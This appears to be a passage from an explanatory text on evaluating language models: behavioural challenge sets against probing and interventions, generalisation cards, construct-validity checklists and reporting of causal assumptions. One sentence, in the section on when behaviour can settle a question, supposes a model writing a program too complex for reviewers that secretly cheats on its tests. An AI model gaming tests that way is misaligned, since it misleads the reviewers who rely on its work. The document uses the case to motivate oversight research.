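To fix the errors, the engineers need to know which sentences cause them. A challenge set can show that the model chooses the correct verb in 98 per cent of sentences without a distractor and 88 per cent of those with one. The engineers can then add suitable training examples and test the model on new sentences. A probe might show that the sixth layer encodes the subject's number, but the engineers could not easily use that to improve the training set.

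A claim about linguistic knowledge needs a more varied challenge set. A model that matches the verb to the first noun would fail on sentences such as "Near the boats, the boy is smiling", and invented nouns would provide fewer clues from meaning. If the model fails, a probe can test whether its hidden states still separate singular from plural subjects. If they do, the team should not conclude that the model has failed to learn the distinction.

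To locate the mechanism, the team could use a probe to find layers where the subject's number is decodable. The probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the number there, so the team would then edit the hidden states in those layers and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". The tutorial has no completed form for interventions, although Belinkov and colleagues discuss them as an alternative to purely correlational probing. A team that chose only between probing and challenge sets would probably pick probing and stop before testing whether the model uses the number.

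In this example, the choice of method depends mostly on the goal and the required access. The team could not search for a mechanism if it could reach the model only through a service that returns text. The questions about users matter more for how the team presents its results. A manager without training can understand "wrong in 12 of 100 sentences", but not a comparison of probe accuracies across layers.

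### When behaviour can settle the question

Internal methods should arguably be used mainly for questions that behavioural tests cannot answer. If people can easily trigger and recognise a fault, they can collect examples, label them and retrain the model. A method that reads hidden states has to do better than this, and often will not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers often propose interpretability methods without adequately comparing them with simpler alternatives, including behavioural methods.

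Agreement errors are easy to trigger and recognise, so the engineers in the example have little reason to look inside the model. They would have more reason if nobody could judge the model's outputs. For instance, a model might write a program too complicated for its reviewers to check, while its hidden states contain evidence that the program cheats on its tests.

Looking inside a model can also help when the inputs that would expose a problem are unavailable. For example, a classifier might learn to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It could have learned to recognize the professions or just the genders. Without biographies of male nurses or female professors, the team can't tell which from the classifier's answers, but it might be able to by finding out which features the classifier uses. In the agreement example,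 by contrast, anyone can write the kind of input needed, such as "Near the boats, the boy is smiling".

This argument applies only when the aim is a model that behaves well. A researcher who wants to know how a network computes agreement has a reason to study its internals even if the network never makes a mistake. She should still run the behavioural test first to find out whether there is a successful computation to explain.

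### What the questionnaire leaves out

Belinkov and colleagues ask about goals and users, but not about whether a method's assumptions hold. Two teams might both train a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If one team uses only sentences in which the subject is the first noun, and the other also includes sentences in which another noun comes first, their completed forms could be identical even though the second team has much better evidence. The tutorial covers such problems in its discussion of each method's limitations, but not in the questionnaire.

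Belinkov and colleagues say that the questionnaire can help researchers assess what a study contributes or choose an approach to a problem, but they do not report testing this. One could test it by giving two groups of researchers the same problems, letting only one group use the questionnaire, and having experts rate the resulting study plans without knowing who wrote them. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a broadly similar comparison for CheckList, counting the bugs that people found with and without it.

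No one has yet shown that the form improves decisions. It takes only a few minutes and makes a team state its goal before starting. These are reasonable reasons to use it as a teaching aid, but weak reasons to treat a completed form as evidence of a sound study.

### Describing the gap between training and test

The question of whether to blame the model or its training data depends on how the test differs from that data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, propose an "evaluation card" on which researchers record this difference. The project, known as GenBench, draws on a review of 449 papers. The card has five parts:

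- *Motivation*: practical, cognitive, intrinsic (did the model learn the task as intended?) or fairness.
- *Type of generalisation*: compositional, structural, or across tasks, languages or domains, as well as robustness.
- *Type of shift*: how the distribution of the data changes.
- *Source of the shift*: whether the difference occurs naturally, comes from dividing natural data in a particular way, or comes from data that researchers generated.
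- *Locus of the shift*: between which stages it occurs, such as pretraining and testing.

The type of shift has a precise meaning. One can write the probability of an input $x$ with the correct output $y$ as

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x).$$

In a *covariate* shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same. In a *label* shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, and in a *full* shift both do. Testing on sentences with several distractors involves a covariate shift, because these sentences are rarer in ordinary text but follow the same rule. Testing a model trained on standard English with a dialect with different agreement rules would involve a label shift, so it would be unfair to count every departure from the dialect's rules as a failure to learn.

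For a test like BLiMP on a pretrained model, a researcher might enter "intrinsic" for the motivation, "structural" for the type of generalisation, "generated" for the source of the shift, and "between pretraining and testing" for its locus. If she cannot inspect the training text, she should mark the type of shift as "assumed", so that readers know nobody has checked how unfamiliar the sentences are.

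Hupkes and colleagues argue that a researcher's motivation affects which conclusions they can draw. Suppose a model fails on sentences with three distractors. An engineer with a practical motivation may not mind, because users almost never write such sentences. For a researcher with an intrinsic motivation, the failure suggests that the model has not learned the general rule. For a researcher with a cognitive motivation, it may even count in the model's favour if people make the same errors. The card distinguishes these last two motivations, which the tutorial's questionnaire combines under its "scientific" goal.

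### Construct validity as a checklist

A team that has settled on a challenge set still has to make sure that the set measures what the team thinks it measures. Psychologists call this *construct validity*. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, turned it into a checklist with eight recommendations, after 29 experts had reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Here is how the checklist might apply to a test of agreement across distractors:

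| Recommendation | Application to the agreement test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State which subjects, verbs and distractors the test covers, and score different constructions separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Compare probabilities, so that the model does not also have to follow instructions |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample verbs and sentence structures from a defined range, and check the items |
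| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If the pairs come from BLiMP, report its known weaknesses and compare the results |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items unpublished and look for the others in training text |
| Use statistical methods | Report the number of items and the uncertainty of each score |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether failures go with distractors or with something else, such as rare verbs |
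| Justify construct validity | Explain why these sentences and this score support the claim |

The review suggests that benchmark developers often skip these steps. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4 per cent came with some justification of their validity. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These figures depend on expert judgement, and when two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little.

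The engineers' test illustrates why uncertainty matters. Suppose their model scores 88 per cent on 200 sentences with distractors and 91 per cent on 200 new ones after the fix. If the items are independent, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{200} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{200}} \approx 0.06,$$

or six percentage points. An improvement of three points could easily be chance. With 2,000 sentences in each set, the margin would shrink to 1.9 points. Sentences from a single template resemble one another, however, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

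Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its developers gave their model a calculator to keep arithmetic mistakes from hiding its reasoning, but Bean and colleagues would build such a safeguard into the benchmark itself. They also cite later tests in which models did significantly worse on new but similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. They conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support. A team that measures agreement across distractors should be equally careful about drawing conclusions about syntax.

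They recommend using the checklist early in a benchmark's design, then publishing it as an appendix with a reason for each skipped item. They do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, since developers sometimes have to make practical trade-offs.

Some of the checklist can also become a calculation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from two long-standing requirements. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (*discriminant validity*). The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, which in its usual form is

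$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, $\mu_j$ is the test's average score, $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and the error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else. If the scores and ability are standardised and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their $\lambda$ values. Two good agreement tests with $\lambda$ values of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. If the second test depended mostly on rare vocabulary and had a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the correlation would be only 0.18.

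One can read Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of 32 models as a test of convergent validity between syntax probes and BLiMP. The structural probe's correlation with BLiMP was about 0.28, which is low for two measures of the same ability. This correlation does not show which measure is flawed, and the narrow range of BLiMP scores may have lowered it.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

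Researchers who study a model's internals have no checklist as established as those for benchmarks, but several groups have proposed reporting rules. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) address the gap in the tutorial's questionnaire most directly. They borrow a norm from economics, where researchers must state the assumptions that justify a causal claim.

Their protocol requires authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. Authors should also test each core assumption, analyze what happens if it fails, or describe the evidence that would count against it. They should then discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

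For probing combined with the removal of information, Lin and Liu list three assumptions. Applied to the search for the agreement mechanism, they are:

- *Causal locality*: the subject's number is concentrated in a few neurons or a small subspace of the hidden state.
- *Intervention completeness*: the edit removes all the information about number.
- *Behavioural sufficiency*: the change in the model's choice of verb reflects the loss of that information, and not other damage.

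Writing down what the edit may have missed or damaged helps the team interpret its results. If the edit leaves some information about number in place, an unchanged verb does not show that the model ignores number. The verb may also change because the edit damaged other information, so a change does not by itself show that the model uses number.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers that Lin and Liu had deliberately selected. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In the second, two coders found no such section in any of 30 papers, but they worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they were unlikely to find a section in the main text. The argument for disclosure is stronger than the audits and does not depend on them, because readers cannot evaluate a causal claim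 without knowing what it assumes.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists common mistakes and a remedy for each. For probing, the mistake is to treat a correlation as a cause, and the remedy is to follow up with an intervention. This is good advice for a team that wants to locate a mechanism, but a team that claims only that grammatical number is decodable doesn't need the intervention. The paper's advice for all internal methods includes running the method on random models or scrambled labels, testing explanations on new data, and reporting negative cases.

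They also describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared directly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes choosing between competing explanations of a model by judging them on virtues such as simplicity and unification, which it finds current methods often neglect.

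Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop guidelines together on a public platform, where they could also post replications, criticisms and negative results. They recommend keeping the requirements minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The platform is still a proposal, and would be useful only if enough researchers took part.
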